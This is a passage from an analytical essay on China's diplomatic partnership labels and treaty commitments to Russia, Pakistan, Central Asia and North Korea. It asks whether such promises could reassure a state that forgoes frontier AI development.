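The wording varies here too. Timor-Leste agreed in 2024 only to "work towards" a community, which Mardell considers a step below building one. Cambodia's 2025 statement refers to an "all-weather community with a shared future in the new era", and the African Union has a similar phrase. Neither Cambodia nor the African Union is an all-weather partner in the stricter sense, because their partnership labels do not include "all-weather".

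In this case the partner gives more than it receives. Mardell describes the joint statements as endorsements of China's view of world order that do not necessarily bring any material benefit, so they are a weak reward for a state giving up something valuable. Agreeing to the phrase also does not settle a country's disputes with China. Vietnam has accepted it but still disputes islands in the South China Sea with China.

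Mardell's comparison of Serbia and Hungary suggests how China uses partnership labels and communities side by side. In May 2024 Hungary received its all-weather label but no community, while Serbia kept a plain comprehensive strategic partnership and became the first European country to have a community with China. Mardell attributes the difference to Serbia's deeper economic and cultural links with China, including billions of dollars in Chinese loans, and to Hungary's usefulness as a member of the European Union and NATO. He probably underrates China's economic ties with Hungary, since the Chinese company CATL had already chosen the country for a very large battery factory. Still, Hungary was not obviously the closer friend, despite its higher label. Orly reports that Chinese officials also speak of an "ironclad friendship" with Serbia, as they do with Pakistan and Cambodia. That expression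 has no fixed place in the hierarchy either.

### Countries outside the ladder

Some of China's most important relationships have no partnership label. North Korea, the only country with a Chinese defence treaty in force, has "traditional friendly and cooperative relations" with China. A ranking based only on partnership labels would therefore leave out the strongest written commitment China has made.

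Cuba is another close friend of China without a partnership. Its leaders have endorsed a China-Cuba community with a shared future, and China calls the relationship a "special friendship". Mardell suggests that Cuba itself may have preferred not to have a formal rank.

The United States and Japan are outside the ranking for the opposite reason. China agreed with Washington to work towards a partnership, and a year later it announced one with Japan. China no longer calls either relationship a partnership, and Xiang acknowledges that both have "regressed", which he blames on a Cold War mentality in Western countries. China's relationship with Japan is officially a "mutually beneficial" one based on common strategic interests. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xi gave relations with the United States a new title, a "constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability". Both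 formulas include the word "strategic", but neither denotes a partnership. Xiang insists that China attaches great importance to both relationships, and China's willingness to hold regular talks on AI with Washington supports this.

### Who becomes a partner?

Two statistical studies test whether China gives its partnership labels mainly to like-minded governments, and both find that material interests matter a great deal. If like-mindedness were the main criterion, a partner's label would be some evidence of its political loyalty.

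Strüver listed every relationship that China had called a partnership and asked what made a country likely to sign its first one. He covered all sovereign states from 1990 to 2014, which gave him 3,062 observations, each for one country in one year. He used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no event. Once a country had signed, he dropped its later years, so his results cover entry into the network but not promotion within it.

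He measured economic and strategic interest by the size of a country's economy relative to its distance from China, its share of world oil and metal production, its dependence on trade with China, and its share of military power in its own region. He measured ideology by the country's democracy score, whether it had a socialist legal tradition, and how closely it voted with China in the United Nations General Assembly.

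A country's share of regional military power had the largest effect. Moving from the lowest to the highest share raised the average probability of a first partnership in a given year from 1.2 to 32.4 percent. For oil and metals, the same change raised it from 1.7 to 10.9 percent. Ideology mattered much less, adding about three percentage points at most. Countries that voted like China were somewhat more likely to become partners, but so were democracies, and a shared socialist legacy made no clear difference.

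Strüver's results are less secure than these figures suggest, because they rest on only 63 first partnerships. When he corrected for that small number, the effect of market size was no longer statistically reliable. In another version of the model that accounted for each country's average trade dependence and voting record, the effects of democracy and UN voting also faded, and a socialist legal tradition did make partnership more likely. Regional power remained important in every version that covered all countries. Among the rich members of the OECD, market size mattered instead, though Strüver warns against relying on results from such small groups.

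Li and Ye used similar country-by-year data for 1991 to 2014. They found that an extra $10 billion of national income raised the odds of a partnership by 28 percent, and an extra $1 billion of foreign investment raised them by 11 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the probability rose by a smaller percentage in each case. Sharing a border with China multiplied the odds by about ten.

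Li and Ye found no clear effect from fuel exports, which seems to contradict Strüver, but the two studies used different measures. Li and Ye used fuel as a share of a country's own exports, so a minor producer that exports little else scores high, whereas Strüver used shares of world production. The two studies broadly agree on UN voting, though Li and Ye sensibly caution that countries may vote with China because they are already partners.

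They also argue that China seeks partners to relieve pressure from the United States, since partnerships became more likely as the power gap between the two countries widened. But that gap is the same for every potential partner in a given year, so it can help explain when China signed partnerships but not why it chose one country over another.

In a second test, Li and Ye asked which countries get a comprehensive strategic label rather than a lower one. They report general support for their expectation that neighbours would rank higher, but their own figures seem to show the opposite. They coded the highest label as 1 and the lowest as 3, so the positive coefficient for neighbours means a lower label. Bordering China apparently makes a country much more likely to become a partner of some kind, but not necessarily a high-ranking one.

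Both studies end in 2014, before the mass promotions in Africa and before China extended the "all-weather" label beyond Pakistan. Neither examines whether China did more in a crisis for countries with higher labels. They suggest that China chooses partners largely for their markets, resources and regional importance. The few middle-sized states that could afford to try building frontier AI already have these attractions, and most have a label. Beijing would sacrifice almost nothing by giving such a state a better title, whether or not the state gave up frontier AI.

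### Three partners with one label

China ranks Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Bahrain as comprehensive strategic partners. Xi raised Saudi Arabia and Iran to that level on a single trip in January 2016, less than three weeks after Saudi Arabia broke off diplomatic relations with Iran. The Emirates followed in 2018.

Equal labels suit a government that wants oil, trade and influence throughout the Gulf. The Diplomat describes China's aim as building a presence in the region without alienating the United States or any state there. By giving Saudi Arabia and Iran the same title in 2016, Xi avoided choosing between them. Siding with Saudi Arabia would have put the Iranian relationship at risk, and siding with Iran would have done China even more harm.

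China does sometimes have to choose between partners, however, and their ranks don't help predict its choice. Iran holds three small islands in the Gulf that the Emirates claim. In December 2022 China signed a joint statement with the Gulf Arab states that supported the Emirates' efforts to resolve the dispute peacefully. Iran, which considers its ownership not open to discussion, summoned the Chinese ambassador to complain. Iran and the Emirates had the same rank, but China leaned towards the Emirates on this point. In March 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran and the war spread across the region, Wang Yi was even-handed again, saying that the sovereignty, security and territorial integrity of Iran and of the Gulf states should all be respected.

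The Emirates are among the few middle-sized states rich enough to attempt frontier AI. China currently gives them the same rank as Iran, one of the neighbours they would most want protection from if they gave up frontier AI in exchange for Chinese friendship. Promotion to all-weather partner would put them above Iran on paper, but they would still need to ask what China would do if Iran attacked them.

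## What do China's partnership treaties and statements bind it to do?

China's duties to a partner come from the documents the two governments sign, so a promotion to all-weather partner does not by itself give China any new duty. China has signed several treaties that oblige it to respect a border, stay out of hostile alliances or hold talks when a partner feels threatened. It has signed no known treaty since 1982 that obliges it to fight for another state.

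### Statement or treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A document's status depends on whether the governments meant to bind themselves legally. A government that ignores a joint statement risks embarrassment and its partner's anger, but one that breaks a treaty also breaks international law. The other party can then demand redress and, after a serious breach, suspend or end the treaty.

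A document's title does not settle whether it is binding, so governments can later disagree about what they signed. In 1984 China and Britain signed a "joint declaration" on the future of Hong Kong, which they registered with the United Nations as a treaty. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed it as a historical document with no practical significance. Britain insisted that it was still in force but could not take China to court over it without China's consent.

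Under a 1990 Chinese law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, must ratify friendship treaties and other political treaties, but leaders can issue a joint statement on their own authority. If a text never went to the legislature, Beijing probably does not regard it as a political treaty, whatever its title.

China and Russia signed a friendship treaty and issued a joint statement in Moscow on 16 July 2001. Only the treaty needed ratification. The two countries later sent both documents to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, whose *Letter dated 14 August 2001* (2001) lists them separately. In the statement, the presidents praised the treaty as "an important milestone", according to the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

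### Joint statements

A joint statement can lead to a treaty. In November 2003 Presidents Hu Jintao and Pervez Musharraf signed a political declaration on the direction of Chinese-Pakistani cooperation, reproduced in USC's *China-Pakistan Joint Declaration, November 11, 2003* (2003). A treaty followed in 2005, and the two governments welcomed its entry into force in a joint statement of February 2006. But the 2003 declaration did not oblige either government to conclude a treaty.

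The most extravagant language tends to appear in statements because it commits the parties to little there. In February 2022 China and Russia declared that their friendship had "no limits". In a later joint statement (unofficial English copy on Euro2day), they called their relations "a more advanced form of interstate interaction" than a military alliance. That description gives neither country a duty to help the other.

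### The plan with Iran

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Iranian counterpart, Mohammad Javad Zarif, signed a 25-year cooperation plan in Tehran on 27 March 2021. Neither government has published it. The January 2016 joint statement that made Iran a comprehensive strategic partner had mentioned talks on a 25-year agreement. Two days after the signing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the plan contained no specific contracts or numerical targets and was not aimed at any third party. Iranian officials described it as a road map.

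Most of the striking claims about China's plan with Iran come from a leaked draft. In July 2020 The New York Times reported on the 18-page document, under which China would invest in Iranian banking, telecommunications, ports and railways, and would receive discounted oil for 25 years. The draft also provided for joint exercises, weapons research and intelligence sharing. Nobody has shown that the signed plan contains these provisions. The often-repeated figure of $400 billion in Chinese investment comes from press reports, and neither government has confirmed it.

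There is no record of either country's legislature voting on the plan, although Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties. If the plan is only a road map, either side can abandon it without breaching a legal obligation. The secrecy also weakens Iran's position, because outsiders cannot compare China's conduct with a text they have never seen, and neglecting the plan would therefore do little harm to China's reputation. A state that gave up frontier AI in return for Chinese promises would have good reason to insist that they be published.

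### The agreement with the Solomon Islands

The Solomon Islands, a Pacific state of well under a million people, signed a security agreement with China in April 2022. The prime minister, Manasseh Sogavare, wanted help keeping order after riots in the capital, Honiara, the previous November. The two governments have not published the agreement, but a draft leaked in March 2022.

Under the draft, the Solomon Islands could ask China to send police, armed police and military personnel to maintain order, protect lives and property, or respond to disasters. With the islands' consent, Chinese ships could visit and take on supplies, and Chinese forces could protect Chinese citizens and projects there. These clauses allow China to act but don't require it to, so it could refuse a request for help without breaking the agreement.

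The draft agreement was to take effect on signature and last five years, then renew automatically unless one side ended it. The two governments would settle any dispute by consulting each other. If the signed agreement has the same terms, its first five years end in April 2027. Sogavare's government did not put the agreement to a vote in parliament.

The Solomon Islands signed their security agreement with China less than three years after the two countries established diplomatic relations, and did not become a comprehensive strategic partner until July 2023. Yet the agreement mentions sending soldiers, which few known Chinese agreements with higher-ranked partners do. It would be a poor model for a state that feared foreign attack, because it mainly covers disorder at home, where Chinese help would go to whoever was in government.

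### Treaties against hostile blocs

China's friendship treaties carry more legal weight than its partnership statements. In a typical one, the two countries promise restraint. They accept each other's borders, renounce force against each other and agree to stay out of alliances directed against the other.

Premier Wen Jiabao and Pakistan's prime minister, Shaukat Aziz, signed such a treaty in Islamabad on 5 April 2005. Zhao (2005), in the China Daily report *China, Pakistan sign cooperation treaty*, described it as a pledge to raise the strategic partnership to a higher level. Pakistan's ambassador to China, Salman Bashir, went further, telling reporters that China had given a "clear and unambiguous, categorical assurance" to defend Pakistan's sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity, according to a newspaper report reprinted in IPRI Journal's *Documents*. In the same briefing,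 he said the two countries would support each other's efforts to safeguard their territory. That is a weaker promise, because a country can support its partner's efforts with money, weapons or a vote at the United Nations, without sending troops.

C3S's *China* (2006), by the former Indian official D. S. Rajan, says China's treaty with Pakistan mainly obliges each country not to join alliances or blocs that harm the other's sovereignty, security or territory. Neither may sign a treaty with a third country that would cause such harm. Rajan noticed that Pakistani officials stressed security while Chinese officials played it down. Jia Qinglin, a senior Chinese leader, called the treaty a blueprint for future relations. Yu Dunxin, a Chinese scholar, said it bound the two countries to act as close allies against any foreign threat, but he was not speaking for the government.

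China published the treaty's full text the day after the signing. According to Rajan, Pakistan still had not done so by December 2006, so Pakistanis who relied on their own government had only summaries such as Bashir's. Bashir had reason to make the treaty sound strong, since he wanted India to hear it.

The treaty entered into force on 4 January 2006, after China's National People's Congress and the Pakistani cabinet approved it, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Pakistan Exchange the Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (2006). China's friendship treaties of that decade commonly ran for twenty years, then renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave a year's notice. If the Pakistani treaty follows that pattern, its first term ended in January 2026. Neither government appears to have ended it.

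China signed a similar treaty with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan in Astana on 17 June 2025. All six promised not to use or threaten force, affirmed that borders are inviolable and agreed to support one another's "core interests", a phrase that for Beijing includes Taiwan. They also promised not to join "any alliance or group against other parties", according to Xinhua's *China, Central Asian countries reaffirm support for independence, sovereignty* (2025). Xinhua's summary includes no duty to consult when one of them is threatened.

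The promise about borders has practical value because China once claimed large areas of the region. Tajikistan gave up about 1,000 square kilometres in 2011 to settle its dispute with China. The promises also bind the Central Asian states toward one another, including Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, whose forces fought on their shared border in 2021 and 2022. If fighting resumed, the side that started it would break the treaty, but the published promises would not require China to step in.

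Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan also belong to the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led alliance whose members promise to help one another if attacked. The 2025 treaty does not affect its parties' rights and duties under other treaties, Interfax reported, so the three still have Russia's promise to defend them as well as China's promise of restraint. According to Trend's *Kazakh Kurultai ratifies treaty on permanent good-neighborliness with China, Central Asia*, the parties also intend to build trust in defence, the defence industry and security, which provides a basis for cooperation but not for a defence guarantee.

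*Dawn of a new era*, a China Daily article (Cao, 2025), describes the treaty as giving everlasting friendship a legal form. But a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is not bound by its terms until it ratifies, and ratification has taken time. Kyrgyzstan's parliament approved the treaty in September 2025 and the president then signed the ratification law, according to 24.kg's *Treaty on Good-Neighborliness with Central Asian countries and China ratified*. Kazakhstan's parliament approved it only on 3 December 2026, almost eighteen months after the signing, and then sent the ratification law to the president.

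The treaty's title calls the good-neighbourliness "permanent", but Xinhua's summary gives neither an end date nor a procedure for leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give a year's notice. If the full text has no exit clause, the treaty would be harder to leave than the Russian one, although a country could stop cooperating without formally withdrawing.

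### The duty to consult Russia

The strongest of these texts is the 2001 treaty with Russia, the *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2001). Its 25 articles cover subjects from borders to rare animals. Pacific Forum (2001) called it an "Everything-and-Nothing" treaty, which is fair on defence but too harsh on borders. In article 6, the two countries declared that they had no territorial claims on each other and agreed to leave the unsettled sections of the border as they were while they negotiated. In 2004 they settled those sections of the border, where their soldiers had fought in 1969.

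Article 8 of China's treaty with Russia bars either country from joining an alliance or bloc, or signing a treaty with a third country, that compromises the other's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. Neither may let a third country use its territory to endanger the other. China therefore cannot host an American base aimed at Siberia, and it gets the same protection from Russia. A small state would probably find the clause more restrictive, since its territory is more likely to interest a foreign power. The United Arab Emirates, for example, hosts American forces and could hardly accept such wording without worrying Washington. If the clause covered AI, the parties would also need to decide whether an American-run data centre could count as a threat.

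Some Chinese scholars read China's treaty with Russia as banning alliances. Sun Zhuangzhi, who directs the Russian institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, listed the refusal of allied relations among its basic provisions, Xinhua's Russian-language service reported in July 2026. His reading fits China's policy better than it fits the treaty's wording. The ban in article 8 seems to cover only alliances that harm the other party, and the version in China's treaty with Pakistan, as Rajan quotes it, supports that interpretation. Under article 22 the treaty is not directed against any third country, but this does not stop China and Russia from signing a separate defence treaty. China's policy is a greater obstacle to an alliance with Russia than the treaty is.

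Under Article 9 of China's treaty with Russia, if either country believes that peace is under threat, that its security interests are involved or that it faces aggression, the two must "immediately hold contacts and consultations in order to eliminate such threats". One country's judgement is enough to trigger this duty, but the duty is only to consult. China could hold talks with Russia, decline to do anything more, and still comply with the article.

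Poland invoked NATO's consultation clause in 2025, which led to extra air patrols, but NATO members also have a joint command and a promise of mutual defence. China and Russia have neither, so the value of their consultations depends on what each is willing to do at the time. Consultation can still help, because it gives the threatened country a right to be heard early and makes it clear when a partner stays silent.

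China's legislature ratified the treaty in October 2001, and Russia's ratification law followed in January 2002, according to Wikipedia's *2001 Sino-Russian Treaty of Friendship*. The treaty entered into force on 28 February 2002. Under article 25, it lasts twenty years, then renews for five years at a time unless either country gives written notice a year before the term ends. In June 2021 the two countries extended it for five years from February 2022, according to another copy of the article.

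China and Russia have since extended their friendship treaty again. In February 2026 the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that it would renew automatically for five years, according to El Balad's *روسيا تعلن تمديد معاهدة حسن الجوار والصداقة والتعاون لمدة 5 سنوات*. Xi and Putin agreed on an extension in Beijing on 20 May (Xinhua's *China-Russia treaty of good-neighborliness and friendly cooperation further extended* (2026)), and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this in July (Global Times' *China and Russia to expand cooperation, inject greater stability and confidence* (2026)). The renewal did not legally require the leaders' agreement. The deadline for giving notice passed in February 2026, so the treaty should now run until February 2032. It has no clause that lets either country leave mid-term.

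### Nobody to judge a breach

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, calls the treaty "a solid legal foundation" for cooperation (Wang, 2026, *China, Russia pioneer new major-country relations model*). Article 2 requires the two countries to settle their differences peacefully, in line with the United Nations Charter and international law. But the treaty names no court or arbitrator, so in practice this means negotiation.

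International courts are unlikely to enforce these treaties. China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so another state can sue it there only if China agrees or a treaty between them allows it. When the Philippines brought an arbitration case over the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, China refused to take part and rejected the 2016 ruling. If China broke a friendship treaty, its partner would have the right to end the treaty, but that would do little for a state that still needed the protection.

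The promises differ in how easily a partner could prove a breach. Joining a hostile alliance or lending territory for an attack would be hard to hide, and a refusal to consult would be just as obvious, at least to the partner. Pressure is much harder to prove, because a government can present a trade restriction as a health or safety measure.

### Asking for the article, not the title

A higher partnership label does not always come with a more binding agreement. Iran is a comprehensive strategic partner, but its main agreement with China is a secret road map. Ukraine ranks lower than Iran, yet it has a 2013 friendship treaty with China. Japan has no partnership label, but it and China renounced force against each other in their 1978 peace and friendship treaty. North Korea also has no label, but it has the 1961 defence treaty.

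A state asked to forgo frontier AI might therefore do better to ask for specific treaty articles than for a higher partnership title. Article 2 of China's treaty with Russia is the closest existing model for a promise not to coerce. China and Russia promise not to use or threaten force against each other, and not to apply pressure by "economic and other means". They also reaffirm that neither will be the first to use nuclear weapons against the other. "Other means" is broad enough to cover cutting off access to AI models, though a careful negotiator would want that stated explicitly.

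China made this promise to a nuclear power that could retaliate. South Korea was a strategic cooperative partner but had no friendship treaty with China, so it had no such article to cite in 2017. That year, after Seoul accepted an American missile defence system, China curbed group tourism and closed many shops belonging to the Korean company Lotte. Such an article would have given Seoul a stronger legal complaint, but it would not have reopened the shops, and China denied imposing sanctions.

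## What does the 1961 treaty with North Korea promise?

China's 1961 treaty with North Korea, its only defence treaty still in force, requires each country to give the other military help against an attack. Chinese officials still celebrate the treaty every few years. They seldom mention this duty, and several Chinese scholars think it no longer matters much.

### How China came to sign

China did not want this alliance at first. Khang Vu, a political scientist, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Xi draws a line on North Korea's alliance demands* that Beijing feared North Korea would start a war and drag China into it. China was originally willing to sign only after Korean unification. It dropped this condition when it began competing with the Soviet Union for North Korea's loyalty.

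The historian Chen Jian, in *Is Beijing Bound to Defend North Korea during War?*, describes a rushed negotiation. Earlier treaty talks had made no real progress. Then North Korea's foreign minister told the Chinese ambassador that Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, would leave for Moscow on 29 June 1961 to sign a treaty of mutual assistance. Between 26 and 30 June, Beijing and Pyongyang agreed to sign one too. Kim signed the Soviet treaty on 6 July, added a stop in Beijing to his trip home, and signed the Chinese treaty with Premier Zhou Enlai on 11 July. The Chinese treaty copied the Soviet one almost word for word.

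China had been unwilling to make this promise, but North Korea got it within days because another patron had made it first. A state with offers from both Washington and Beijing might be able to do the same today.

### The articles

Under Article 2, if an attack by one or more states puts either country at war, the other must "immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal", according to the English translation in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance* (1961). On paper this is firmer than NATO's Article 5, because it expressly requires military help. But the 1961 treaty creates no joint command and no procedure for deciding whether an attack has occurred.

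Under article 3, neither country may join an alliance or bloc directed against the other, or take part in "any action or measure" directed against it. Article 4 requires them to keep consulting on all important international questions that concern both. This duty is wider than the one in China's 2001 treaty with Russia because it does not depend on a threat, but less urgent because it sets no time for talks to begin. In article 5 they promise each other economic and technical aid, and in article 6 they agree that Korea must unify "along peaceful and democratic lines".

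Article 7 keeps the treaty in force until both countries agree to amend or end it.

### The renewal that never happens

Many accounts give the treaty an expiry date. NK News, a specialist news site, reported in 2019 that the two countries had to renew it every 20 years. In July 2021 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un had pledged to renew it for another 20 years, as their predecessors had in 1981 and 2001. A Hiru News explainer for the 2026 anniversary, *What is the China-North Korea treaty*, still gives 2021 as the last renewal.

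Article 7 sets no fixed term. It keeps the treaty in force until China and North Korea agree to amend or end it. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin confirmed this in July 2021 when a reporter asked about automatic extension (Global Times, *China-North Korea friendship treaty 'remains in effect' all the time*, 2021). *China's Only Ally*, a 2021 paper by Charles Parton and James Byrne for the British defence think tank RUSI, wrongly says that the treaty lasts until either side revokes it.

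The Chinese treaty's lack of an end date has made a practical difference. The Soviet treaty ran for ten years and then renewed every five years unless one side gave a year's notice. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia declined to renew it in 1995, and it ended in 1996, according to The National Interest's *The Renewed Russia-North Korea Alliance* (2024). The replacement Russia offered in 2000 provided only for consultation in times of danger. Russia thus ended one of North Korea's two guarantees without breaking a promise. China was also moving closer to South Korea in the 1990s, but its treaty never came up for renewal, so it had no convenient date on which to drop its guarantee.

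### Would China have to fight?

Chen says China would have no duty to join a war that North Korea started, for example by attacking the United States, because Article 2 covers a country that comes under armed attack. Vu thinks the wording is vaguer than that, and that China, to please Pyongyang, deliberately left open what it would do if North Korea struck first.

Chen's reading fits the text better. North Korea agreed to peaceful unification in article 6, so it can hardly claim help with a forcible one. China's conduct during the Cold War also fits his reading. In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*. Beijing declared "firm support" for Pyongyang and warned Washington to remember the Korean War, although its relations with North Korea were then poor. In April 1975, with communist forces about to win in Vietnam, Kim Il Sung went to Beijing to ask for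 backing for a "revolutionary war" to unify Korea. Mao Zedong showed no interest, and Deng Xiaoping in effect vetoed it.

The limit became more explicit in 2017, during the nuclear standoff between North Korea and the first Trump administration. The best-known version was an editorial in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. It argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea fired first at American territory, but should step in if the United States and South Korea attacked first to overthrow the North Korean government. The editorial was not a government declaration. Vu notes that North Korea has never acknowledged the limit.

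China might also fight when the treaty does not require it to. North Korea started the Korean War in 1950, and China entered it anyway when American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border. If a failed northern attack brought American troops towards that border again, Beijing would probably consider its own security before article 2.

A more radical view is that the duty no longer exists. Son and Han (2024), in *We Are Brothers but Not Allies*, argue that the treaty became a burden as China sought better relations with Western powers, so Beijing stopped publicly affirming its duty to defend North Korea. Shen and Lin (2024) find evidence of China's shift in American archives, which show that Chinese and American negotiators reached four understandings on Korea between 1971 and 1976. One was to guide the two Koreas towards peaceful talks on unification.

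Under Deng the treaty also clashed with the non-alliance policy. Son and Han argue that Beijing resolved the contradiction by reinterpreting the treaty as a symbol, without a *casus foederis*, the event that triggers an ally's duty to act, and that the security obligation is therefore "no longer functional". This is plausible as a judgement of Beijing's intentions but weaker as law, because one party cannot remove an article by reading it differently, and Wang made no exception for article 2 when he said in 2021 that the treaty remained in effect.

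Some Chinese scholars agree with Son and Han. Shen Zhihua, a prominent historian of the alliance, says the treaty has been a "scrap of paper" since China established relations with South Korea in 1992, according to FPRI's *Russia-China-North Korea Relations* (2025). A Chinese security expert told a 2019 conference in Seoul that the treaty's military part was largely symbolic, according to NK News.

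Others in China say that North Korea has forfeited the treaty's protection. *How "Eternal" Is the Sino-DPRK Alliance?*, an article on the American website 38 North, describes Chinese analysts who think the nuclear programme endangers China's own security and so releases China from article 2. Beijing has reportedly tried to remove the military clause and failed. According to the Lowy Institute, Chinese scholars also thought Pyongyang breached the treaty by declaring itself a nuclear power without consulting China.

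The forfeiture argument is hard to sustain, because the treaty doesn't forbid nuclear weapons and North Korea has complaints of its own. Article 3 bars each party from taking part in measures against the other, yet China backed United Nations sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006 and again in 2016 and 2017. China is not known to have formally claimed a breach. It probably gains more from leaving open whether the treaty still binds it, because Washington then has to allow for Chinese intervention while Pyongyang cannot count on it.

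### The anniversary year

Xi visited Pyongyang on 8 and 9 June 2026, his first trip there in seven years. He promised no change in the importance China attaches to the friendship, its support for Kim Jong Un's leadership, or its commitment to the two countries' shared interests and a "favorable strategic environment". He also proposed more military exchanges, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi, Kim hold talks in Pyongyang, pledge to advance China-DPRK ties* (2026). In ABC Color's *Kim vuelve a China* (2026), the Spanish news agency EFE called the proposal unusual for the two countries and noted that they announced no specific military agreement.

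Vu thinks the main purpose of Xi's trip was to limit the treaty's geographic scope. An estimated 16,000 North Korean soldiers have gone to Russia to fight Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces have killed some of them. In theory, Pyongyang could call those killings an attack and ask for Chinese help. Article 1 refers to peace in "Asia and the world", while article 6 refers only to the Far East. Vu points out that the Chinese account of the talks emphasised Asia and the North Korean account left it out. This is weak evidence, since the Chinese account also has Xi speaking of peace "in the region and the world". Article 2 is a better safeguard for China, because it would be hard to describe soldiers sent to fight abroad as a country under attack.

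China and North Korea held a joint commemoration in Beijing on 10 July, the day before the treaty's 65th anniversary. Premier Li Qiang then told his North Korean counterpart, Pak Thae-song, that they should inherit the "spirit of our treaty", according to The Korea Times' *China celebrates 65th anniversary of treaty with N. Korea* (2026). In their anniversary messages, Xi called the treaty a "political and legal foundation" for the friendship and Kim called it a solid legal foundation, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Kim exchange congratulations over 65th anniversary of China-DPRK Treaty* (2026). Neither leader mentioned a duty to fight. They also did not mention a renewal, which fits Wang's 2021 explanation.

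On 1 December Kim began the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982. Xi recalled the anniversary again and urged both countries to safeguard their "respective strategic interests", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026). That wording leaves each country to protect its own interests, although Xi also promised to protect those they share.

### Russia's rival promise

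North Korea now has a second defence treaty, with Russia, which Kim and Vladimir Putin signed in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024 (Arms Control Association, *North Korea, Russia Strengthen Military Ties*). Article 4 repeats the 1961 promise of immediate military and other help by all means available. It adds that the help must accord with Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence, and with the laws of both countries (Interfax, *Russia-N. Korea strategic partnership treaty aims to protect int'l justice*). The reference to national law gives each government some room to limit its response.

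China's and Russia's treaties with North Korea have similar terms, but only Russia's has led one ally to fight for the other. North Korea, the weaker ally, said in April 2025 that it had sent troops to Russia under article 4 of that treaty. Nobody knows whether Russia would fight for North Korea in return.

According to 38 North's *New Alliance Dynamics in and Around Korea* (2025), Kim calls Russia an ally on the basis of this treaty, while China avoids the word even for its close ties with Moscow. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says Beijing insists on treating the ties among China, Russia and North Korea as three separate relationships to keep its options open with Europe, Japan and South Korea. Yang Moo-jin of the University of North Korean Studies sums up Kim's approach as "Security with Russia, the economy with China" in The Korea Times' *North Korea draws closer to China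 as Russia ties deepen* (2026).

Samuel Ramani of RUSI argues in *Beijing's warm welcome for Kim Jong Un belies tensions over Russia* (2026) that Russia is also willing to risk breaching UN sanctions where China is not. But Russia has paid North Korea poorly. In *Why China is drawing closer to North Korea*, the economist Kim Byung-yeon cites a German-commissioned estimate that North Korean arms and troops were worth up to $9.8 billion to Russia. Identifiable payment in oil, food and military equipment came to no more than $1.2 billion.

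### Why North Korea built the bomb anyway

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, 45 years after it signed the treaty. The test shows that having a Chinese defence treaty was not enough to keep one unusual government from building the bomb. It doesn't show that a Chinese guarantee cannot persuade a state to give up a powerful weapon, because China never offered the treaty in exchange for restraint. Zhou signed it three years before China's first nuclear test, and none of its articles deals with nuclear weapons. North Korea did promise to go without them when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003, but it did not make that promise to China in return for protection. Its leaders' reasons for building the bomb remain secret, and more than one explanation fits the record.

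The simplest explanation for North Korea's nuclear programme is that its leaders doubted China would protect them. Parton and Byrne write that the leaders had seen Beijing negotiate with Washington over Korea in the 1970s and regarded its recognition of South Korea in 1992 as a betrayal. The Russian guarantee lapsed soon afterwards. But the reactor that produced plutonium for North Korea's first weapons began operating in 1986, so the events of the 1990s cannot have started the programme, though they may have strengthened the leaders' resolve. China had withdrawn its last troops from North Korea in 1958, while the United States kept tens of thousands in the South. A North Korean government that feared abandonment would have had little besides the text of article 2 to reassure it.

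Parton and Byrne put more weight on independence. They argue that Kim Jong Un uses nuclear weapons to stop bigger powers, including China, from settling Korean affairs without him. North Korean propagandists boasted that a new rocket could strike the whole of China. North Korea's fear of Chinese influence is understandable, since China accounted for 98 percent of its foreign trade in 2025. Kim Byung-yeon thinks Pyongyang turned to Russia partly to reduce that share. If this explanation is right, a firmer Chinese promise might not have helped and could have made matters worse, because North Korea wanted the bomb partly to protect itself from China's influence. A state that forgoes frontier AI and runs its ministries on Chinese models could develop the same fear.

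Prestige better explains why North Korea keeps its nuclear weapons than why it began building them in secret decades ago. *China's Xi vows to expand ties with North Korea during Pyongyang trip* (Gokce, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the country's nuclear status "absolutely irreversible". Experts told AFP that Pyongyang in effect wants American recognition as a nuclear-armed state before it will hold talks, according to The Standard's *Xi tells North Korea's Kim he has China's 'steadfast support'*. Leif-Eric Easley of Ewha Womans University called the December visit to Beijing a "status victory" for Kim.

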